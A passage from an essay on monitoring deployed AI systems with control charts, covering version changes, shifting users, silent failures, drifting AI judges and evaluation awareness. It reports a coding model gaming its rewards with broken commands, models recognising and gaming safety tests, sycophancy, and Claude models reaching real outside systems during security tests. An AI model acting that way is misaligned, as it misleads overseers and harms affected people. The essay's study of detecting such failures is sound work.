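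Monitoring worked here much as it does in a factory because OpenAI still had the old version and could restore it, and most of the evidence about how that version behaved would still apply. A weekly chart would have been too slow. In six days users had the old model, the new model, the new model with different instructions, and the old model again. If the chart's weeks ran from Monday to Sunday, the episode would have affected two points, each combining data from more than one version.

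OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the measurements look good. It also added sycophancy tests to its release process. Those tests will help catch another sycophantic update, but not a fault that nobody has thought to measure.

### Models that learn while in use

These changes all come in separate steps, so an operator can at least ask which version produced which answers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers what would happen if models changed continuously instead. Developers now train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and release it. The evaluation remains valid until the next release because users get the same model that evaluators tested. Under continual learning, the weights keep changing as people use the model, so each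 interaction can make the evaluation a little more out of date.

The essay gives the example of a coding assistant that refuses to write malicious software when evaluators test it. After release, some users object to its refusals, many of them security professionals with good reasons. If the assistant learns from user satisfaction, it may gradually refuse less often, even though no one has attacked it. Continuous testing does not fully solve the problem, because the assistant also learns from the tests and may learn to behave well only when a request looks like a test.

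These scenarios are hypothetical, and the essay itself says that continual learning has not arrived at scale in frontier models and may be some way off. That was written in January and may be out of date. Early in 2026, Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* also reported that companies froze the weights of frontier models on release, but it quoted Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, as predicting that continual learning would be solved within the year.

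In late November, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) still referred to "basic learning capabilities that these models lack". So the caveat seems to hold for frontier models, in that they do not update their weights as they talk to people. But at least one widely used product is now frequently retrained from use.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor updates its coding model from users' responses. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from use of the current version, converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights, runs its evaluations and releases the result. It can do this as often as every five hours. In A/B tests, users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

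Cursor tests each version before release and freezes it while people use it, so this is not the kind of learning that the Oxford essay describes. That distinction makes little difference to a customer who wants a baseline, because someone who scored 400 answers a week would have about 12 for each version, which lasts five hours, and those 12 would contain an average of 0.6 errors.

Cursor's model also learned to exploit its rewards. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalized for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues report that the editing rate would have fallen steeply if they had not noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward. Charting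 worked here, but it depended on someone tracking how often the model edited code as well as the quality of the edits.

Frequent releases can also hide a slow decline in the same way as a rolling baseline. Suppose each new version refuses harmful requests 0.1 percentage points less often than the one before, and a developer compares the two on separate samples of 1,000 requests. At a refusal rate of about 95%, chance gives the difference a standard deviation of about one point, so the developer will not notice the drop. With a release every five hours, the refusal rate would fall by more than three points in a week. The safeguard is again to compare each release with the launch version. The Oxford essay suggests requiring a new evaluation whenever a model moves too far from the version that evaluators tested.

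Freezing a model to preserve its baseline has drawbacks too, because the control chart stays valid but the system can be worse than an updated one. In *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, Feuerriegel (2026) used five years of Bosch data covering 25 product configurations to predict when machines would need maintenance as new configurations arrived, without losing accuracy on the old ones. Continual learning methods lowered cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as ordinary fine-tuning and separate models for each configuration.

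A system can change even when its weights are frozen. *Or: When Memories Get Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that stored notes and long prompts can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. Operators can inspect and delete such notes, unlike what a model has learned in its weights. But if the shop's assistant keeps notes on each customer, two people who ask the same question may get different answers, and the 400 cases in a weekly sample may come from 400 slightly different systems.

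## When the users change

A company can keep a model, its instructions and its stored notes unchanged and still see a different error rate, because it cannot keep the users or their questions the same. Who the users are and what they ask also affect how much harm an error can do. Bad advice about a marriage or a medicine can do lasting harm, whereas a poor film recommendation wastes an evening.

Suppose a company runs a general-purpose assistant. At first, 95% of conversations are routine questions, which fail 2% of the time, and 5% are requests for personal advice, which fail 10% of the time. The total failure rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 10% = 2.4%. A year later, 10% of conversations are requests for advice. An update has cut routine failures to 1.1%, but advice now fails 14% of the time, perhaps because people bring harder problems. The total is 0.90 × 1.1% + 0.10 × 14%, which is still about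 2.4%.

Failures in advice have nearly tripled, from 0.5 to 1.4 per 100 conversations. The larger share of advice conversations alone would have doubled them, and the higher failure rate accounts for the rest. If a failure in advice does 20 times as much harm as a routine one, the harm per 100 conversations rises from 11.9 units to about 29. The factor of 20 is illustrative, but any factor noticeably above 1 gives an increase. A p-chart of all failures shows no change because it weights every failure equally.

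### How use of ChatGPT and Claude has changed

Real shifts in use have been at least this large. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used automated classifiers to sort about 1.1 million messages. The share unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025, while total messages grew from 451 million a day to 2.6 billion. Over roughly the same year, the share for writing fell from 36% to 24% and for technical help from 12% to about 5%, while requests for information rose from 14% to 24%.

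Personal advice became a common use of ChatGPT faster than OpenAI expected. In May 2025, after withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o update, the company wrote that many users were now bringing ChatGPT very personal problems, which had been less common a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. Chatterji and colleagues classed only 1.9% of messages as about relationships and personal reflection. That is consistent with OpenAI's statement, because 1.9% of the volume in June 2025 is about 50 million messages a day, and the category leaves out advice on subjects such as health. A use with such a small share of messages can matter to millions of people while barely affecting the total error rate.

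The user base has kept changing. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), more than a billion people now use ChatGPT, and the share of messages from people over 35 rose in nearly every country over the past year, by more than 10 percentage points in France and Czechia. Anthropic's March *Economic Index* report (2026) found that personal use of Claude.ai rose from 35% to 42% of conversations in three months. Coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because some students were on holiday, and a rise in sign-ups brought in more casual users.

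Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) provides the best evidence on how failure rates differ by topic. It sampled a million conversations from March and April. In about 6% of them, users asked what they should do in their own lives. An automated grader then judged whether Claude had been sycophantic, for example by dropping a sound position when challenged.

| Guidance conversations | Share with sycophantic behaviour |
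|---|---|
| All topics | 9% |
| Relationships | 25% |
| Spirituality | 38% |
| User pushes back | 18% |
| User does not push back | 9% |

Conversations about relationships made up 12% of the total but, by these figures, about a third of the sycophantic ones. If their share doubled and the rate for every topic stayed the same, the overall rate would rise from 9% to about 11%. Users also affect the rate within a topic. They pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with 15% on average elsewhere, and Claude was more likely to give way when they did. The grader was a Claude model and may have misjudged some conversations, so the large differences between topics are more reliable than the exact rates.

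Anthropic also found questions about medication doses, infant care, immigration and credit card debt. Some people said they turned to Claude because they could not reach or afford a professional. An error does these people more harm, since nobody else is likely to correct it.

### Newcomers and adaptation

When usage shifts, an operator needs to know whether existing users have changed their habits or new users have brought different ones. If newcomers explain the shift, the operator can see this by charting users separately by sign-up date, using dates already on record.

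The evidence conflicts on whether usage changes because existing users behave differently or because new users arrive. Chatterji and colleagues attribute the falling share of work messages mainly to changes within groups of users who joined at the same time. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot through six months of 2024 and found that individuals changed very little. Across the whole service, simple factual lookups fell from 62% of tasks to 49%, and requests to generate text rose from 6% to 12%. Such changes came mostly from newcomers. On measures such as message complexity, the service as a whole changed about three times as much as individuals did.

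The products and periods differ, which may explain the conflict. But the messages from a group of users who joined at the same time can also change when no member's habits do. If people who use ChatGPT for work leave, or move to a company account that the study excludes, the group's remaining messages will be more personal on average. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up, which is some further evidence of change within groups. It also reports that they had tried twice as many kinds of task, but that count is cumulative and cannot fall.

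People do adapt when they have a reason to and can see the results. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, asked 1,893 people to reproduce a target image by writing at least ten prompts, with a bonus for the best results. They randomly assigned participants to an older image model, DALL-E 2, or to versions of its successor, DALL-E 3. People with the newer model produced closer copies. To find out why, the researchers ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3 and split the gain into two parts:

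total gain = (new model, old prompts − old model, old prompts) + (new model, new prompts − new model, old prompts)

The model itself accounted for 51% of the gain, and people's changes to their prompts accounted for 49%.

An operator who tests an updated system on stored questions measures only the first part, and in this experiment would have found about half of the improvement. Adaptation can also raise the error rate if people who see better answers start to ask harder questions.

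Outside the laboratory, users' habits seem to form early and change mainly when the model does. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied about 140,000 chatbot sessions from 7,955 users. Most settled on a few ways of phrasing requests within a handful of sessions, but began experimenting again when they moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. An operator who starts a new baseline straight after an update may therefore be measuring users while their habits are still changing. The sessions come from WildChat, a public collection whose conversations Hicke and Tomlinson found to resemble those of unusually active users, so ordinary users may experiment less.

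### Users who leave

A failing system can appear to improve because the people it fails stop using it. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, describe the number of users in group k by

λₖ(t+1) = λₖ(t) · ν(Rₖ) + bₖ

where Rₖ is the group's error rate, ν(Rₖ) is the share of its users who stay, and bₖ is the number of newcomers. In the simplest version, the share who leave each period equals the error rate.

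Suppose a system answers 2% of one group's questions wrongly and 10% of another's. Each group starts with 100 users, gains 100 a week, and loses a share of its users each week equal to its error rate. Everyone asks the same number of questions. The average error rate at launch is 6%. After a year the first group has about 3,300 users and the second about 1,000, so the average has fallen to 3.9%, and it will eventually approach 3.3%. If people rate right answers well and wrong ones badly, average ratings rise too. But the system is no more accurate for either group, and half of all new users still face the 10% error rate.

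Retraining on the remaining users can widen the gap. In a simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues, two groups began with equal numbers and similar accuracy. One group became slightly smaller by chance. Each new model then suited the larger group a little better, and after 500 rounds the smaller group had almost disappeared. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) proves for a related mathematical model that the difference in retention between two groups grows over time, even under some common fairness rules.

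Departures are hard to separate from learning in real data. In its March report, Anthropic found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about five percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation, or three to four points after allowing for differences such as the task. They may have learned to use Claude better, or people who got poor results may have left. Anthropic notes that it does not observe those who left. The Copilot study's results fit selection better than learning, because its most active users were already more successful in their early conversations.

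Bad personal advice can instead make people stay. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or one that could disagree with them. The sycophantic model's users felt about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Across the experiments, participants rated sycophantic answers as better and were more inclined to use the model again. Retention and ratings are therefore poor substitutes for scoring the advice itself, because high values may mean that the advice is good, that the people it failed have left, or that it flatters those who remain.

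### One chart for each group

The obvious remedy is to chart advice separately. If reviewers in the opening example score a random 400 conversations a week, the choice of measure makes a large difference.

| What the company charts | At first | A year later | Upper limit | Chance of an alarm each week, a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All failures, per 100 conversations | 2.4 | 2.4 | 4.7 | under 1% |
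| Failures per 100 advice conversations | 10 | 14 | 24 | about 5% |
| Advice failures, per 100 conversations of any kind | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 | about 33% |

The failure rate within advice is calculated from only 40 conversations a week, so its limits are wide. The last measure detects the change much sooner because both the growing share of advice and the higher failure rate affect it. It can't be used to separate the two effects, but it tracks the number of people who get bad advice, which matters most here.

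Measuring sycophancy by topic has already helped in practice. After finding so much of it in relationship conversations, Anthropic built training scenarios from the ways users push back. When tested on continuing real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Other parts of the training had also changed, so Anthropic cannot say how much of the improvement came from the new scenarios.

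However, someone must first define the groups. A company that set up its charts in early 2024 might have had one for programming and one for writing, but none for personal advice. When it thinks of a new category, it can sort old conversations again if it has kept them and can still score the answers. The number of categories also grows. Chatterji and colleagues used 24 for the topics of conversations, and a year later OpenAI used a classifier with 53 to count the tasks people had tried.

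Each group also needs enough cases. Relationship guidance made up roughly 0.7% of the Claude conversations in Anthropic's sample, so a random 400 would contain about three. An automated classifier can find more, but it would have to search nearly 28,000 conversations to collect 200. In the opening example, where the increase is from 10% to 14%, scoring 200 advice conversations a week would raise the weekly chance of detecting it from about 5% to 18%.

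More charts also mean more false alarms. If each chart has the usual 0.27% chance of a false alarm each week, a company with 53 independent charts has a 13% chance of at least one in any week and can expect about seven a year. The company would have to widen the limits from three standard deviations to about four to bring the weekly chance for the whole set back to 0.27%. The chance of detecting the rise in advice failures with 200 cases would then fall from 18% to about 3%. Scoring 200 conversations for every chart would also take 10,600 reviews a week.

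Users' ordinary routines also cause alarms. Anthropic (2026) found in its June *Economic Index* report that personal use made up about 35% of Claude conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. If a control chart sampled 400 conversations a day and used weekdays as its baseline, its upper limit would be about 42%, so it would signal nearly every Saturday and Sunday. Comparing Saturdays only with other Saturdays solves that problem. Yearly events are harder to handle because a baseline gains only one observation of each per year. For example, tax questions were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May.

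Privacy limits which groups of users a company can chart. Automated classifiers can count topics without anyone reading a message, but they reveal much less about who is asking. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) gives ages only for users who reported them and guesses gender from first names. Chatterji and colleagues excluded people who said they were under 18, logged-out users and anyone who had opted out of sharing messages for training, and they could not see occupation figures for groups of fewer than 100 users. These rules apply to published research, and a company's safety staff may see more. But the rules protect people by hiding small groups, where a high failure rate is easiest to miss.

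When nobody knows who belongs to which group, a low total failure rate does not rule out a high rate in one group. The total can be 2.4% even when a group with 5% of the conversations has a failure rate of 48%. Hashimoto and colleagues developed a training method that limits the expected loss for every group above a chosen size and does not require knowing who is in each group. This can protect a group that no chart covers, but it does not identify which group needs help.

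## Why failures stay invisible until they do harm

A rising failure rate in one small group can be a silent failure, a deterioration that the monitored measures do not show before it does harm. A failure can stay silent because it affects too few requests to move an average, or because nobody measures the kind of harm it does. Several small faults can also overlap and look like ordinary variation, and the measuring instrument itself can change. Anthropic has published detailed reports on two incidents in which several of these causes occurred together.

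### Three bugs in August 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains why Claude's answers got worse for some users between early August and early September 2025. On August 5, 0.8% of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model started going to servers configured for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16% in one hour on August 31. Users whose first request went to a wrong server tended to stay on it for their follow-ups. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

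Two more bugs appeared in the last week of August. A faulty server configuration made Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. New code for choosing each token also exposed an old compiler fault that sometimes discarded the most probable token. Engineers had added a workaround for a related problem in December 2024 and removed it in August because they thought they had fixed the cause, but it had also been hiding the compiler fault. The fault depended on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

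Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not easily distinguish the first reports from normal variation in feedback. It began investigating in late August, after complaints became more frequent and persistent. Even when complaints jumped on August 29, staff did not immediately connect them with a traffic change that had seemed routine. Each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so the complaints did not suggest a single cause.

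Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline either, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A test that scores only the finished task can record a success even when the user saw several mistakes along the way. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made it harder to find examples of the problem.

### What an average hides

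The 0.8% figure shows how little a fault can move an average. If a fault affects a share f of requests and raises their failure rate from p to q, the total failure rate becomes

p + f(q − p)

Anthropic did not publish how often the affected requests failed. Suppose they failed half the time, against a norm of 5%. With 0.8% of requests affected, the total rises only to 5.36%. A p-chart has an even chance of an alarm when this increase equals the three-sigma margin, 3√(p(1−p)/n), so a single batch needs about

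n = 9p(1−p) / [f(q − p)]²

scored cases. Here that is 0.4275 / 0.0036², or about 33,000. At 400 scored answers a week, the online shop would take a year and a half to collect that many.

| Share of requests affected | Total failure rate | Cases for an even chance of an alarm | Chance of an alarm with 400 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 5.36% | about 33,000 | about 0.6% |
| 4% | 6.8% | about 1,300 | about 11% |
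| 16% | 12.2% | about 80 | about 99% |

Because f is squared in the formula, a fault that affects half as many requests takes four times as many cases to detect. Combining several weeks of reviews would not have helped much in August. In the 24 days before the traffic change, reviewers scoring 400 cases a week would have covered about 1,370 cases and found about 69 ordinary errors plus five more from the fault, but that total typically varies by about eight through chance alone.

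At 16%, 400 cases are usually enough, but only if they come from the affected hour. A sample of 400 spread evenly over a week includes only two or three from each hour.

A small share of requests can account for many failures. If a service handles a million requests a day, 0.8% is 8,000 requests. Half of these would now fail, compared with 400 before, so the fault would cause 3,600 extra failures a day while raising the total failure rate by only 0.36 percentage points.

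If the company charted the affected requests separately, 20 of them would be enough to detect the fault. Four errors would put the chart outside its limits, and at a 50% failure rate, 20 requests would almost certainly produce at least that many. But if engineers had known that these requests were going to the wrong servers, they would have corrected the routing. Separate charts help only when the company happens to have grouped its traffic in a way that separates the affected requests from the rest.

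In *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), a simulated monitoring system scored answers on several criteria, and the simulation lowered their quality on one criterion for one topic. When the decline was mild, a monitor that pooled all the topics never detected it, even with an expensive AI model grading 30% of the answers. Separate monitors for each topic could detect it with the same amount of grading. This test favoured the separate monitors, because the simulated fault was confined to a topic that already had its own monitor.

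### Three product changes in spring 2026

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the harness. The model's weights and the servers running it were working normally.

| Change | In effect | Where it applied | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Users who kept the default setting | Less intelligent answers |
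| A bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sessions left idle for more than an hour | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
| An instruction to keep replies short | April 16 to April 20 | Claude Code running any of three recent models | Worse code |

Each change got past Anthropic's checks for a different reason. Tests of the change to reasoning effort did show slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks, but Anthropic considered this a good tradeoff until users objected. A control chart could have measured the loss more precisely, but it could not have shown how much quality users were willing to give up for speed.

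The bug that deleted earlier reasoning passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and employee trials. It appeared only in sessions that someone had left and resumed, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside Anthropic. The company believes the bug also caused seemingly unrelated complaints about usage limits running out too fast.

Anthropic tested the instruction to keep replies short for several weeks, and the evaluations it had chosen showed no decline. Later, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. A drop of that size is easy to miss even with the right test. If a model passes 80% of 500 tasks, the standard deviation of the difference between two runs of the same system can be as high as about 2.5 percentage points.

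The changes overlapped, which made the problem harder to diagnose. They affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked to Anthropic like "broad, inconsistent degradation". Overlap can also make a successful repair look useless. Suppose one fault has raised a 5% error rate to 7%, and engineers fix it in the same week that another fault adds two points. The error rate stays at 7%, so the engineers may conclude that they had the wrong cause and undo the repair. When Anthropic restored the higher reasoning effort on April 7, the bug that deleted earlier reasoning remained active for another three days.

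Control charts do little to reveal such failures, because three small faults, each with a removable cause, can leave the total inside its control limits. An engineer following the chart would treat all three as common-cause variation.

A record of how a system works can change well before the share of tasks it finishes does. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an audit by a user, Stella Laurenzo, of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading or editing a file). Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing first. Anthropic's report does not confirm every claim in the audit, but the symptoms closely match the causes it identified.

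### When the measuring instrument changes

All these calculations assume that reviewers apply the same standard throughout. A factory can check its gauge for consistency by measuring the same reference part repeatedly. Since the part stays the same, a different reading means the gauge has changed. Many companies now use an AI judge, a language model that grades another system's answers, and they can replace or update the judge as easily as the system it grades.

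The error rate on the chart depends on the judge as well as the system. If the true error rate is p, and the judge catches a share s of wrong answers and wrongly rejects a share a of right ones, the chart will on average show

ps + (1 − p)a

Suppose a system's true error rate is 5%, and the judge rejects 90% of wrong answers and 1% of right ones. The chart shows a rejection rate of about 5.5%. Then the true error rate rises to 8%, while an update to the judge makes it catch only 57% of wrong answers. The chart still shows about 5.5%. If the system had stayed the same and the update had instead made the judge reject 5% of right answers, while still catching 90% of wrong ones, the chart would have risen to about 9.3%, above its upper limit of 8.9%.

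A constant bias matters much less for a control chart than a changing one, because it affects the baseline and the new results equally. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, found that AI judges scored consistently but inaccurately, each with its own bias. Such a judge is unreliable for measuring how good the essays are, but it could still show whether they were getting worse, provided that neither the judge nor the kind of essay changed.

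Judges change, and an update does not necessarily make them better or even stricter. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive judges from two model families on four sets of answers. The only reliable improvements came from replacing the smallest Qwen3 model with the next size up, on two of the four sets. None of the nine comparisons between successive MiniMax releases showed a reliable gain. Even MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers it was comparing.

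Asking the same judge several times helped little. On one difficult set, the smallest judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with a majority of five. Yang and colleagues found that its votes nearly always erred together, so the extra votes added little information.

An update can also leave an AI judge unable to tell good work from bad. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three openly available models score the same machine-learning research proposals. The new Qwen version was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation, and the new Gemma version may have been slightly stricter. The new Mistral-Small version gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals in its top 30% were not in the old version's top 30%.

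The Mistral judge still wrote a specific assessment of each proposal, so someone reading a few of its comments would have had no reason to suspect a fault. A control chart of its average score could settle at a new, very steady level. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of scores. The same version of the judge graded computer code normally, so a check on one kind of work does not show that a judge is reliable on another.

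Zhang and Yang distinguish three kinds of change in a judge that call for different responses. If the judge has become uniformly stricter or more lenient, the operator can adjust the scores. If it now ranks the work differently, adjusting the scores can't recover the old ranking, so the operator has to rescore the cases or keep the old judge. If it gives nearly everything the same score, the operator should not use it. The operator can't tell which change has occurred from the average score, which is what a control chart usually plots.

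Harder questions can make even an unchanged judge less consistent. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the average test-retest reliability of 16 judges fell from 0.943 to 0.911 on a harder set of comparisons. For GPT-4o-mini, the share of verdicts that depended on the order of the answers rose from 12.7% to 38.0%. Two of the newer judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, became less sensitive to order on the harder set. If an operator's customers start asking harder questions, both the system's performance and the judge's consistency may therefore change, and whether the judge becomes more or less consistent depends on which judge the operator uses.

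The closest equivalent of a factory's reference part is a fixed set of answers that people have graded. The current judge regrades some of them regularly, and if its scores move away from the human grades, the judge has changed. Li tested this with a real update, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised average scores on most criteria by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 reference answers and frequent checks, the method detected the update in all 60 simulated runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 reference answers and checks run a quarter as often, it detected the update in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

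When checks on a judge are sparse, a change in the judge can be mistaken for a fault in the product. When Li simulated a much harsher judge, the lower scores triggered the product alarm before the sparse checks had detected the judge's new standard. In 48 of 60 runs on the first dataset, the monitoring wrongly attributed the lower scores to the product. A company that made this mistake might withdraw a working system.

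The reference answers can also go out of date. Once the shop shortens its returns period, an answer that people graded as correct is now wrong. A judge that correctly applies the new rule would reject it and appear to have become unreliable. People have to regrade the reference set whenever the right answers change, and the operator then needs a new baseline for the judge.

### Benchmarks that models outgrow or recognise

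A fixed benchmark, or standard set of test questions, can lose its usefulness as models improve. It is saturated when nearly every model gets nearly every question right. If a model answers 99% of 500 questions correctly, only five errors remain, so further improvement is almost impossible to measure.

Saturation can also hide a decline. Suppose an update makes a model fail an extra 10% of difficult tasks but only an extra 0.1% of easy ones. The model would make an average of half an extra error on a benchmark of 500 easy questions, while customers with difficult tasks would notice the problem at once. Replacing the easy questions with hard ones restores the test's sensitivity, but the new scores are not directly comparable with the old ones.

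Many models can now detect when they are being tested. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no ability to do this to nearly the level of American models within a few months. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, its score is a poor guide to how it behaves in ordinary use.

Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in safety tests with their behaviour in similar situations in real use. In long tasks, the models had to decide how to respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct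 and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions.

Hsu and Arnesen found the largest gaps in the models that most often wrongly guessed a test's purpose. This variation between models matters for a control chart, whereas a constant gap would not. If a new version guesses better than the last one, its score can improve even if its behaviour in ordinary use has not.

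Developers can more easily measure how often a model recognises a test than how much recognising it changes the model's behaviour. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures. In 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the investigators found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and linked those signs to a choice it made. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been, which readers need to know to correct the scores.

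The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before release. In December, its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. A chart that relies on those properties may therefore become less informative with each new model, even if the operator collects the data in the same way.

### What users notice and what they miss

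Anthropic's two incidents are also the best argument that silent failures need not go unnoticed for long. Users saw that something was wrong, and the company found and reversed the faults. After the second incident, Anthropic said that feedback and reproducible examples from users had made this possible. It has since changed how it tests and releases updates.

User reports can come from anywhere in the traffic, which gives them an important advantage over a small scored sample. Suppose that in the service with a million requests a day and a 5% failure rate, users notice nine in ten failures and report one in a hundred of those they notice. The service then receives about 450 reports a day. A fault in 0.8% of requests causes 3,600 extra failures a day, and so about 32 extra reports. Over 24 days that adds nearly 800 reports, while chance typically moves the total by only about 100. A count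 of reports could therefore reveal a fault that 400 scored cases a week would almost certainly miss.

That calculation assumes that the ordinary level of complaints is stable. If holidays or news coverage can change it by 10% for several weeks, the change is 45 reports a day, more than the fault adds. This may be why Anthropic's early reports were hard to interpret. The misrouting began on August 5, and the company fixed its routing on September 4. The following spring, users had the lower reasoning effort for 34 days.

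A month of worse programming help wastes people's time and money, but many users can see that the code does not work. Users are much less likely to report an error they cannot recognise, such as a plausible but wrong dose of medicine. If they notice only one in 50 of the extra failures, the fault in the example produces less than one extra report a day. Months may pass before anyone can tell from the outcome that the advice was wrong. Users may even welcome a harmful change, as many did when GPT-4o became more sycophantic.

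In some uses, nobody reads the AI system's answers. InfoQ quotes a Reddit user who pointed out that people working directly with Claude Code can see a drop in quality and correct it, but in automated pipelines the drop goes unnoticed "until 3 tasks downstream". By then, other software may have acted on the bad output many times. The final error may also look like a fault in a later step, so the complaint goes to the wrong team.

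The people harmed may not be users. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. No customer was using the models, so no user could report the problem.

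Anthropic found the first three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some transcripts, and Anthropic discovered a fourth case, from January 2026, only after staff found the missing ones in August. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. A random sample of 400 from the original 141,000 transcripts would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of the first three cases.

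Rollback is limited too, because it only restores an earlier version of the system. That is most of what users of a programming tool need, but it cannot withdraw advice a patient has already followed or undo a model's access to someone else's computers seven months earlier.

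## What repaired statistical methods can recover

Defenders of process control can reply that these failures affect only the old charts, and that newer statistics do not need a stable baseline. Xie (2026) makes the general case in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, which treats a deployed language model as a stream of prompts, answers and feedback in which each exchange may depend on earlier ones. An operator scores each exchange, for example on whether the answer was correct, and looks for lasting changes in the scores. Xie calls this a problem of statistical process control, but concedes that exchangeability is hard to justify for such a stream. Data are exchangeable if every ordering is equally likely, which rules out drift. Whether the reply succeeds therefore depends on what each new method assumes instead.

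### Charts that allow for known variation

An operator who knows why results vary can predict each result and chart the residuals. Hospitals use charts of this kind, adjusted for patient risk, so that a unit with sicker patients does not look worse than it is.

The system in the earlier example gets 2% of routine cases and 12% of complex cases wrong. If complex cases rise from 20% to 60% of the 400 that reviewers score each week, the expected number of errors rises from 16 to 32. An ordinary p-chart would probably give an alarm, but a residual chart would not, because the system does as well as before on each kind of case. The residual chart also helps in the earlier example where an easier mix hid a rise in routine errors. There it compares about 16 errors with an expected 10, and has roughly a 19% chance of giving an alarm each week.

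This chart needs labels, a record of each case's type, and reliable baseline error rates for every type. It also does not detect harm from a harder mix of cases. In the first example, the chart gives no signal even though twice as many people get wrong answers. That is correct if the operator is judging the model, but not if the operator is deciding whether to keep offering the service.

Residuals can also cancel out. Suppose a model correctly estimates a 30% chance of readmission for half of a hospital's patients and 10% for the other half, and so predicts that nobody will return. Its error rate is 20%. If the two groups' true risks then swap, the error rate is still 20% and the average residual is still zero.

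*Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts* (Wu and Apley, 2026) uses a chart that can detect this swap. For each labelled case, the method computes a score vector, which has one number for each model parameter. Each number measures how strongly the case would pull that parameter up or down in a refit. The pulls average exactly zero over the training data, because fitting the model means finding the parameters at which they balance. If the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes, new cases start to pull in a consistent direction. In the readmission example, with one parameter per group, the average pull is −0.1 for one group and +0.1 for the other.

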